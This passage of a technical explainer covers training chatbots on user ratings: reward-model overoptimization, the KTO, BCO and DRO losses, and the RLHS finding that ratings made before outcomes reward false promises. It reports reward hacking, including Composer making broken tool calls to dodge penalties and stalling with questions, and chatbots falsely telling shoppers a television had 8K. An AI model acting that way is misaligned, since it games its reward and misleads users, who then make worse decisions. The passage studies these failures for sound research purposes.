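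A constraint can also cap the ratings reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the point beyond which raising each reward lowered overall quality, then used learned weights to hold the rewards near those points, which improved their evaluation scores. They worked with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and both the rewards and the evaluation were automatic text measures, so it's unclear how much carries over to a chatbot with millions of users. Still, a cap suits a reward based on hearts, because a friendly reply doesn't need to keep getting friendlier.

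### Stopping early

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a policy can usefully be optimized against a reward model. They used one "gold" reward model in place of humans and trained a second on its labels. Optimizing the policy too hard against the second model can lower the gold model's scores for its replies, so it may be better to stop before the second model's reward peaks.

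To find the stopping point, engineers need a measure that isn't part of the training, and they need to decide which reward to stop for. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that different rewards stop being useful at different moments, so one stopping point for a combination will be too late for some and too early for others. A heart reward that mainly teaches tone may stop being useful long before the helpfulness reward does. All three of Meta's heart versions followed the same training recipe, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping sooner would have avoided the goodbyes.

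Nie and colleagues adopted a limit of this kind after version 12 of their social chatbot. Their reward model for user traffic scored that version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a normal range of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, users who chatted at all engaged 2.9% less. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two models, as a warning. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement rose again. That is encouraging, but the team also made other changes, including to its annotation guidelines on emojis, and the threshold is based mostly on one failure.

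### Refreshing the ratings model

A team can also collect clicks on the new policy's replies and retrain the ratings model on them. If users don't leave hearts on a goodbye they didn't want, the new data will contain many goodbyes without hearts, and "bye" will lose its advantage. This wouldn't take long, because a million replies from the aggressive version would include about 28,000 with "bye". Those would get about 36 hearts at the average rate and about 72 at double the rate, a large enough difference to notice.

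Adding a new month's data to the training of Nie and colleagues' preference model raised its accuracy on that month from 57.2% to 72.1%. But this model learned from annotators, and no published experiment isolates the effect of retraining on a model that predicts users' clicks. Retraining also can't help where users really do prefer the worse reply.

Some companies learn directly from live reactions, without a reward model in between. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in an A/B test on a video recommender. Training on users' reactions increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a reward model. A chatbot that gets one heart per thousand replies would learn very slowly this way, whereas a recommender gets a reaction to nearly everything it shows.

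Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does have enough user reactions to train its model Composer on them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns these reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. In A/B tests, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.3% more of the model's edits stayed in the code.

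Fresh feedback didn't prevent reward hacking here either. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the bad reward. The company fixed this by counting those calls as failures. A chatbot could avoid bad rewards in a similar way if its training dropped every unrated reply, because a bad reply that nobody rated would go unpenalized.

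Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since part of its reward came from the edits it made and it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Edits became steadily rarer until the team noticed and changed the reward. Meta's heart reward, by contrast, had made questions less common. Neither reward accounted for whether the user needed the question.

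## Training directly on unpaired ratings with KTO

A team can also skip the ratings model and use KTO to train the policy directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its predecessor, direct preference optimization (DPO), can't do this because it needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one preferred over the other.

### Why DPO needs a second reply

DPO starts from the usual reinforcement learning objective, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible replies. Solving for the reward gives

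$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

A policy therefore implies a reward for every reply. The first term measures how much more probable the policy has made the reply than the reference model did, and the second depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every text the model could write. DPO avoids the problem by putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where subtracting one reply's reward from the other's removes β log Z(x):

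$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

The tenant's log entry contains one reply, so there is nothing to subtract and Z(x) stays in the equation. Engineers could generate a second reply and treat it as the worse one, but no user has judged it, and it might be better.

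### The KTO loss, term by term

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the missing reply with a reference point. The idea comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In their account, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. They feel each further gain less than the one before, and a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them.

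The first term in KTO is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The log-ratio is zero for every reply when training starts. A log-ratio of 5 means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write that exact reply. A 200-token reply reaches a log-ratio of 5 if each token becomes only about 2.5% more probable.

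The second term is the reference point z₀, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it properly would mean having the policy write new replies throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of m examples and shifts the replies by one place, so that each prompt gets the next example's reply. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

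$$\hat z_0 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1}=y_1$$

In a batch of three, the tenant's question might be paired with a pasta recipe, the request for a recipe with a poem, and the request for a poem with the letter to the landlord. If the log-ratios are 3, −1 and 4, z₀ is their average, 2. The matched replies would give a less typical figure, because training is pushing their probabilities up or down. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased, and a pasta recipe is unlike what the policy would tell a tenant.

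The third term is the value of the reply, which depends on its label:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the user liked it}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if the user disliked it}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for a liked reply and λ_U for a disliked one. These two weights set how much likes and dislikes count. The function σ flattens at both ends, and a larger β makes it flatten earlier, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

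Kahneman and Tversky's value function raises the gain or loss to a power, which made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues used σ instead. They also concede that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value money in a gamble. Prospect theory inspired the formula's shape, but the case for KTO has to rest on experiments.

### One update in numbers

Training treats z₀ as a constant. With u = β(r_θ − z₀), each example moves the policy's weights along

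$$\pm\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

with a plus for a liked reply and a minus for a disliked one. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is largest, at 0.25, when the log-ratio equals z₀. For β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and weights of 1, it takes these values:

| Reply | Log-ratio | u | Value | σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.244 |
| Liked | 60 | 5.8 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
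| Liked | −60 | −6.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Disliked | 5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.244 |

The liked reply with a log-ratio of 5 gets nearly the largest possible push. At 60, the push is about 80 times weaker because the policy already strongly favours the reply. The liked reply at −60 also gets very little push, even though the policy has learned the opposite of what the user wanted.

On the first step, every log-ratio is zero and so is z₀. All examples then have a factor of 0.25, and KTO raises the probability of liked replies and lowers that of disliked ones. The factors start to differ only as the policy moves away from the reference model.

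Long replies reach the flat parts of σ sooner because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If every token becomes 10% more probable, a 50-token reply has a log-ratio of about 5 and a 600-token reply has one of about 57. At that point the long reply has almost no further effect on training, while the short one still has some.

### Weighting likes and dislikes

Users rarely leave equal numbers of likes and dislikes. If n_D is the number of liked replies and n_U the number of disliked ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

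$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

For a log with 1,000 likes and 250 dislikes, setting λ_D to 1 makes this ratio 4/λ_U, so λ_U should lie between about 2.7 and 4. At 4, the two groups have the same total weight. Lower values favour the likes, the reverse of the loss aversion in prospect theory. The team suspects that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. Where bad replies do more damage, as with toxic language, a λ_U above 4 may work better.

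The range is only a starting point for tuning. In one experiment with equal numbers of good and bad replies, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 stayed within the range but lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6% to 45.4%.

The weights also affect which replies KTO reinforces. Suppose a fraction p of the ratings on a certain kind of reply are likes. The average push on the probability of such replies is proportional to pλ_D − (1 − p)λ_U, which is positive only if p is greater than λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). In the log with 1,000 likes, that threshold is 80% when λ_U is 4 and 73% when it is 2.7. A reply that 75% of raters like would therefore become less probable when λ_U is 4 but more probable when it is 2.7.

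Hearts are hard to use with KTO. At Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a team that counted every unrated reply as a dislike would have to give each heart, including any left by accident, about 1,000 to 1,500 times the weight of an unrated reply. Training on hearts alone avoids this weighting but loses most of what distinguishes KTO. With only good examples and a small β, Ethayarajh and colleagues got results similar to those of supervised fine-tuning.

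Of the remaining settings, the learning rate matters most, and it usually has to be two to ten times as high as for DPO. The team suggests starting at 0.000005 for a model with eight billion parameters. If the log-ratios of liked replies fall along with those of disliked ones, the rate is probably too high. The default β is 0.1, but values up to 0.5 suit a model that has already been through post-training, as any deployed chatbot has.

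### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on three Llama and four Pythia models, ranging from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using three public preference data sets. GPT-4 judged the trained models' replies against the replies that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate. When supervised fine-tuning came first, KTO matched DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

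In another comparison, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Replacing DPO with KTO raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%, but lowered its score on a multilingual question-answering test from 36.5 to 31.2.

KTO might have benefited from data that originally came in pairs, so the team tested it with the pairs broken up. They first discarded a random 90% of the good replies and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one. A Llama model with seven billion parameters still did better when trained this way than when trained with DPO on the full data. In a second test, they kept only one reply to each prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. A Mistral model trained on the rest won 63.1% of its comparisons, against 65.2% with all the replies and 60.0% with DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of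 nearly four points, so this test is stronger evidence that KTO can do without pairs than that it beats DPO. When KTO was trained on all the replies, human judges preferred its model's reply to the reference answer 72.9% of the time, significantly more than the 62.1% for the DPO model.

All of these labels came from academic preference data rather than live clicks. The team split each pair into single replies and labeled the winner good and the loser bad, even though a losing reply can be a good answer. As in Han and colleagues' experiment with split pairs, the prompt gave no clue to the label, even after the team discarded replies at random. In a click log, the prompt often does give a clue. Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests of such methods in real deployments.

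### Misclicks and rare truths

They also prove that an example's influence on training approaches zero as its log-ratio moves far from z₀ in either direction. All log-ratios begin at zero, so no example starts far from z₀. But a liked reply becomes hard to learn if training on other examples makes it much less probable, and it then has little influence on KTO training.

This is useful when the click was a mistake, as some of the dislikes on BlenderBot 3 probably were. If users liked similar messages in the rest of the log, the dislikes that contradict those ratings gradually stop affecting KTO training.

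KTO also handles disagreement differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the rest prefer B. With equal weights, KTO's updates always make A more probable relative to B. DPO settles at a fixed point, where the ratio of A's probability to B's is

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}\times\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)}$$

For β = 0.1, the first factor is about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write B as A, the best policy under DPO is still more likely to write B, even though the majority preferred A. Ratios that large are common between whole replies because a reply's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

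But the majority can be wrong. Suppose most of the liked answers to questions about moving out confidently say that one month's notice is enough, while a few tell the user to check the lease. As training makes the first kind more probable, the second may become less probable. With β = 0.1, a liked answer's effect on training falls to half its maximum once its log-ratio is about 18 below z₀. For a 300-token reply, that takes an average drop of about 6% in each token's probability. KTO can reduce the weight of a rare correct answer just as it does a misclick's, because both are likes that the rest of the data contradicts.

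Lowering β delays this. At 0.01, the push doesn't halve until the log-ratio is about 176 below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest combining a lower β with more passes over the data if the model is learning too little. Liked replies whose value has dropped below 0.05 get less than a fifth of the maximum push, and engineers can have people read a sample of them. If many are correct answers to difficult questions, KTO is discarding examples the model should learn from.

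Binary classifier optimization (BCO), developed by Jung and colleagues, keeps learning from hard examples. It treats β times the policy's log-ratio as a classifier's score and trains it with the same cross-entropy loss that a ratings model uses. The update from a liked reply is then proportional to 1 − σ(u), without KTO's extra factor σ(u). For the liked reply at −60 in the table, with the same reference point, this is 0.998 instead of 0.002, or nearly 500 times as large. BCO is therefore more likely to learn from rare but correct ratings, but misclicks also produce its largest updates.

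The two methods also push σ(u) towards different values. If 60% of raters like a kind of reply, BCO with equal weights settles at σ(u) = 0.6, while KTO keeps pushing σ(u) towards 1, though more and more weakly. KTO therefore treats a reply that 60% of raters like much as it treats one that 95% like.

BCO's reference point is the midpoint between the average scores of liked and disliked replies, and it can be negative. Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's floor at zero hinders training. To learn, the policy has to make some of the reference model's replies less probable, so the average log-ratio should be able to fall below zero. In their experiments, KTO's estimate of z₀ collapsed to zero.

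Larger updates on hard examples may not help by themselves. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with log σ in KTO, which makes it respond to hard examples as BCO does, accuracy fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard. But they kept KTO's reference point, so they didn't test BCO as a whole.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Jung and colleagues reported less favourable results for KTO in the 2025 version of their paper. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with three to eight billion parameters, on two preference data sets. KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but mostly did worse than DPO, while BCO usually matched DPO.

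They also used HelpSteer2, a data set in which replies have helpfulness scores and most prompts come from conversations people shared online. They counted a top score as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. KTO beat DPO only on the smaller models, while BCO beat DPO on all four models. This data is closer to a click log than split pairs are, but the scores still came from annotators rather than from the people who wrote the prompts.

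Jung and colleagues used the same settings for every method, except for the number of passes over the data. The shared learning rate may have put KTO at a disadvantage, since KTO usually needs a higher one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the main comparison in 2024 also ran KTO at DPO's learning rate, and KTO did well there.

*Bathys* (2026), a report on AI agents that search for information, reaches the opposite result. Its team trained one model with KTO and another with DPO, drawing on the same pool of good and bad search attempts. They found the KTO model stronger and more stable, and used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Because KTO trained on single attempts and DPO on pairs, the two methods differed in more than the loss function, so the comparison can't show which loss function is better. The labels were also very different from users' thumbs-up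 and thumbs-down ratings, since they came from the agents' own training runs and from contrasting stronger models' searches with failed ones.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. They replaced the mismatched pairs with the average score of the examples in the batch, which requires no extra computation. The trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons after training on one data set and 62.3% after training on another. They didn't test it against a method that uses pairs, so the result shows only that single labels can improve such a model. The model gained more from additional liked examples than from disliked ones, which is consistent with the 2024 advice on weights.

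These results don't support a general ranking of KTO and DPO, because which one performs better seems to depend on the model, the data and the tuning. The comparison matters less for a team that has only unpaired ratings, since DPO requires pairs. A more important question for that team is whether KTO works well despite the way likes cluster around certain prompts.

### One reference point for every prompt

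KTO uses the same z₀ for all examples in a batch, even when their prompts differ. *ToolRec* (2026), which applies KTO to suggested queries in on-device assistants, describes z₀ as an average over the whole data set. A shared reference point can't correct for prompts that get likes regardless of the reply.

In the earlier log, users liked 90 of 100 rated stories and 50 of 100 rated coding replies. With 140 likes and 60 dislikes in total, λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 2 satisfy the balance rule. At the start of training, the average push is proportional to 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on a story and 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on a coding reply. KTO therefore makes a typical story more probable and a typical coding reply less probable. The policy must still answer coding requests, so the lost probability goes to other replies, which nobody has rated and which may be worse.

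With a ratings model, this difference cancels when engineers compare two replies to one prompt, but KTO never makes such a comparison.

Jung and colleagues found signs of this problem in simulated ratings where some kinds of prompt got most of the likes. KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three such data sets. They suspect that KTO needs a stronger base model to handle the imbalance. Their remedy gives more weight to dislikes on prompts where likes are common, and it could be added to KTO through λ_U.

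Direct reward optimisation (DRO) gives each prompt its own reference point. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, went back to the equation that DPO starts from. DPO cancels the term β log Z(x), and KTO in effect assumes that it is the same for the whole batch. DRO calls it V(x) and trains a second network to estimate it. If R is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, the loss is

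$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(R - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{2}$$

When training starts, the best V(x) is the expected share of likes, which is 0.9 for stories and 0.5 for coding. Each liked story then gets an upward push of 0.1, and each disliked story gets a downward push of 0.9, so nine likes and one dislike cancel out. For coding, the pushes are 0.5 in each direction and also cancel. DRO therefore doesn't favour stories just because people in the mood for stories click thumbs up.

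In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline like V(x) only reduces noise, because the policy being trained generates the replies and the baseline's effect averages out. Richemond and colleagues point out that the effect doesn't average out when another model generated the replies, so leaving out V(x) would bias the training. This applies to any log of ratings on replies from an older version of the chatbot.

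The experiments comparing DRO with KTO used UltraFeedback and two T5 models. With a language model as judge, DRO's replies beat KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at three billion. But DRO had the advantage of training on the full numerical scores, while KTO got only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. DRO would lose this advantage on a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which contains only binary labels.

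A test within DRO is better evidence for separate reference points. The smaller model beat its starting point 72.1% of the time with a single value for each batch and 76.6% with multiple values. But UltraFeedback has several replies to the same prompt, which makes V(x) easier to learn. With a click log, the second network would have to estimate V(x) from similar prompts. The squared loss also pushes harder on examples further from their targets, so DRO is sensitive to misclicks, as BCO is.

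### Treating unrated replies as dislikes

A provider with many likes and few dislikes may want to use unrated replies as the bad examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to adapting a model to one person, counting that person's own texts as liked and other people's texts as disliked. But other people's texts also contain plenty of good writing, and training against all of them would teach the model to avoid qualities that everyone wants.

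Their correction estimates how much of the negative data is really good and subtracts that part from the loss. If ℓ₋ is the loss an example would have as a dislike, and α is the good share, the corrected loss on dislikes is

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{liked}}[\ell_-]\Big)$$

With this correction, their method consistently beat the alternatives they tried, including KTO and BCO, on tasks such as writing headlines and reviews in a person's style.

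The correction would be harder to apply to a chatbot's log. If 80% of unrated replies satisfied their readers, α is 0.8, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the difference by five. The subtraction also assumes that liked replies are representative of all good ones. If warm replies get more thumbs-up, the correction will leave good but dry replies among the dislikes.

Ma and colleagues also found that BCO has a weakness when one label is much more common than the other. BCO estimates its reference point from each batch, so when most of the batch is negative, the estimate drifts towards the negative examples. They fixed this by keeping a separate running average for each label and taking the midpoint of the two.

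### Choosing between KTO and a ratings model

KTO's main advantage is its simplicity. It keeps two models in memory, the policy and the reference model, and trains on existing replies. The usual reinforcement learning setup also needs a reward model and a value function, and the policy has to keep generating new replies. A small team can run KTO on a log of rated replies in much the same way as supervised fine-tuning, and can use the disliked replies as well.

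KTO also can't exploit a ratings model's errors, because it uses no ratings model and trains only on logged replies. It can still teach a chatbot to flatter if users liked the flattering replies in the log. Repeating KTO on ratings of each new policy's replies increases the pressure toward flattery, and one study used this method with simulated users.

A ratings model takes more work to build than KTO, but engineers can test it before it affects any policy, limit it to breaking ties, or combine its score with other rewards. With KTO, the closest thing to a score is the policy's log-ratio, which becomes informative only through training.

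A team can add other standards to KTO through the labels. For example, it might count a thumbs up as a like only if the reply also passes a factual check. A check that covered tenancy law would then keep the tenant's letter out of the liked examples. But each reply still gets only a yes or no, so the labels can't show that one reply is slightly friendlier and another much more accurate.

For a general chatbot, a ratings model is usually the better choice, because which replies users like depends heavily on what they ask. KTO fits best when users regularly press both buttons, the prompts are fairly similar, and a recent version of the model wrote the replies. An assistant for one kind of coding task might meet these conditions. A team can also use both methods, as *Bathys* did when it applied KTO before reinforcement learning, though it used search attempts instead of users' ratings.

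The published comparisons test KTO against other methods that train directly on labels, not against a ratings model fitted to the same click log. A team with such a log could run that test by training one policy with KTO and another by rejection sampling with a ratings model, then having annotators compare the two policies' replies to the same recent prompts. The team should break down the results by type of prompt, since KTO's gains on stories could otherwise hide a loss on code.

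## Why a click made while reading rewards satisfaction over task success

Users give most thumbs ratings after reading a reply but before acting on it. They can then judge the reply only by what they expect to come of it, and the reply has just influenced those expectations. This applies whether the provider fits a ratings model to the ratings or trains on them directly with KTO.

### How a false promise earns a thumbs up

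The argument has four steps:

1. A user clicks according to what she believes about the reply. The tenant taps the thumbs up because she thinks one month's notice is enough, whatever her lease requires.
2. The reply helps to form that belief. She didn't know the notice period before she asked, and now she feels sure of it because the chatbot stated it without any doubt.
3. Training makes replies more probable if they get more clicks, however they get them.
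4. A false promise therefore earns as much as a true one until somebody tests it, and users usually click before the test.

Training rewards a false promise as much as a true one. It also creates a bias towards false promises, because a chatbot can make a true promise only when the news is good. When the truth is unwelcome, the chatbot can still make a false promise, which tends to get more thumbs-up clicks than an honest but disappointing answer.

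If some of a chatbot's replies overstate good news and users like those replies slightly more, training will make overstatement more common. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't intend to deceive.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, state the argument formally. In simplified notation, a user reads a reply y and then takes an action a(y), such as buying a television. Let s stand for the facts she can't see, and let U(s, a) measure how well the action serves her if those are the facts. After reading the reply, she gives each possibility s a probability b_y(s). A source that the reply can't influence gives it the probability p(s). The foresight value F and the hindsight value H are then

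$$F(y) = \sum_s b_y(s)\,U(s,a(y)), \qquad H(y) = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s,a(y))$$

The reply affects H only through what the user does. It affects F in two ways, through what she does and through what she believes will happen. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$F(y) = H(y) + \sum_s \big[b_y(s)-p(s)\big]\,U(s,a(y))$$

The last term measures how overoptimistic the reply has made the user. A click made while reading reflects F, so a policy can get more thumbs-up clicks either by helping users act better or by raising their hopes. The term can also be negative, as when a correct answer contains so many caveats that the user doubts it and rates it too low.

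One of the paper's test conversations shows how far the two values can differ. A shopper needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Only the chatbot can see the product details. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. A chatbot trained on immediate judgements told the shopper that B had 8K, and she bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight judgements recommended C.

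Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0 and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement as −1. The score for a suitable purchase is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers it.

Suppose one in five televisions with an unlisted resolution turns out to have 8K, and the shopper believes whatever the chatbot tells her.

| Reply | She buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
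|---|---|---|---|
| "B has 8K and is the cheapest" | B | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| "C is the cheapest with confirmed 8K; B's resolution isn't listed" | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |

B's hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. C's is slightly below 1 because there is a one-in-five chance that B would have met the requirement for $428 less. The false reply scores 0.06 higher when the shopper judges it immediately, but 1.54 lower when the shopper judges it after learning the facts.

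The incentive to make false claims is greater when no option is suitable. In another test conversation, none of the televisions had 8K. Honest advice leads the shopper to buy nothing, so the expected and actual values are both 0. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements claimed that two of the options had 8K. A shopper who believes this and buys the cheaper one expects a value of 1 and gets −1.

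### An experiment that changed only the moment of judgement

To test the argument, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on judgements that differed only in whether the judge knew the outcome. The chatbots advised customers on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each customer had a requirement and three options, each with eight features that the customer had to ask the chatbot about. The chatbot could see whether each feature was present, absent or unspecified.

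Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, simulated the customers. It compared conversations with the chatbots of two competing stores and picked the store with the more satisfactory service. In the immediate condition, it chose without any information about how the purchase had turned out. In the hindsight condition, it was first told whether the chosen product met the requirement. The team collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training in each setting, then measured satisfaction and utility on separate test conversations.

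These are the results for shopping with Llama 2 7B as the chatbot. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Judge knew the outcome | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | No | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Yes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | No | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Yes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate judgements continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Only purchases that don't meet the customer's requirement score below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product that didn't meet theirs. Yet most of these customers gave the chatbot the top rating.

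The simulated customers had instructions to reserve the lowest score for misleading or incorrect information and the highest for clear, accurate and helpful information. They couldn't apply that standard because they couldn't see the facts. A provider that asked users to click thumbs up only for accurate replies would probably have the same problem.

Reinforcement learning did significantly more damage than DPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of replies, so the model has less opportunity to find new kinds of replies that the judge rates highly.

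A Llama 3 model showed the same pattern on restaurant and course advice. There were also signs that the habit spread beyond the training task. After training on shopping alone, the model's accuracy at recognizing made-up answers to questions fell from 57% to 50% in the immediate condition but was 58% in the hindsight condition.

In this experiment, a language model compared pairs of replies, whereas a live click is a rare and noisy rating of a single reply. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of timing but doesn't measure how strong it would be in a real product. The setting also made the effect more likely to appear, because customers couldn't check any of the features, they shopped only once, and the chatbot was rewarded only for satisfaction. A real customer who had been misled would trust the next recommendation less, and a real provider would add other rewards.

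Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people. In ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, the language model preferred the same store as the majority every time. That is reassuring, but a true agreement rate as low as about 70% could still produce ten matches out of ten.

### The same question with human customers

The team then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

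| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. With 100 people per chatbot, the 0.05 difference in their ratings has a margin of error of about 0.28. If the difference is real, an A/B test would need roughly 6,000 people per chatbot to have a good chance of detecting it, and the chatbot that gave worse advice would then score higher.

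Early ratings correlated with utility for the chatbot trained in hindsight, but had no significant correlation with it for the other chatbot. The formula suggests why. If a chatbot leaves users with accurate beliefs, b_y is close to p and the foresight value is close to the hindsight value, so early ratings are a reasonable guide to how things will turn out. Training on those ratings rewards the chatbot for distorting users' beliefs, which makes the next round of ratings less informative. A provider that validated its thumbs data on an early model that left users with accurate beliefs can't assume that ratings of a later model trained on that data will be as informative.

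These participants were acting out a purchase with a requirement someone else had chosen, so their regret is milder than a real buyer's would be. But their responses show that people, like the language model playing customers, can be as satisfied with bad advice as with good advice until they see the result.

### Simulated outcomes as a remedy

A provider can't wait to see how every user's decision turns out before it trains a model, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome. A language model predicts what the user would do after reading the reply and what would follow, and the judge sees this prediction before rating the reply. The model making the prediction must not see the conversation itself, so that a persuasive reply can't make the predicted outcome look better.

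The simulator doesn't have to be very capable, at least for shopping. When the team replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility after reinforcement learning was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate judgements.

Shopping is an easy case, though, because the product table contains the facts that decide the outcome. To predict what will happen to the tenant, a simulator needs her lease. If it doesn't have the lease and, like the chatbot, wrongly treats one month as usually enough, it will predict that the letter works. Simulation removes the reward for persuading the judge, but it can't correct the chatbot's error if the simulator makes the same one.

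The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of the future, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is the benefit at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a week, r lies between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The largest possible error is then 9 with no hindsight, about 2.5 after 12 weeks and about 0.4 after 30. The error shrinks exponentially, but slowly if distant consequences matter nearly as much as immediate ones. If the landlord's demand for extra rent arrives in week six, a simulation that stops at week four will miss it.

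Even after seeing the outcome, a user may not learn that there was a better alternative. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained in hindsight told her that only option A, at $950, had them, and didn't mention option B, which had them for $770. She bought A, which met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain, but her utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Similarly, a tenant who gives three months' notice when one would have been enough could move out smoothly and never find out that she could have saved two months' rent.

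Liang and colleagues also tried giving the judge full information about all the options, which aligned satisfaction with utility. To do this outside a simulated shop, someone would have to identify the options.

### Late clicks and friendly endings at Meta

Real users' clicks have a second problem with timing, which Nie and colleagues call delayed feedback. In Meta's character chats, users often rewarded the final answer but not the clarifying question before it.

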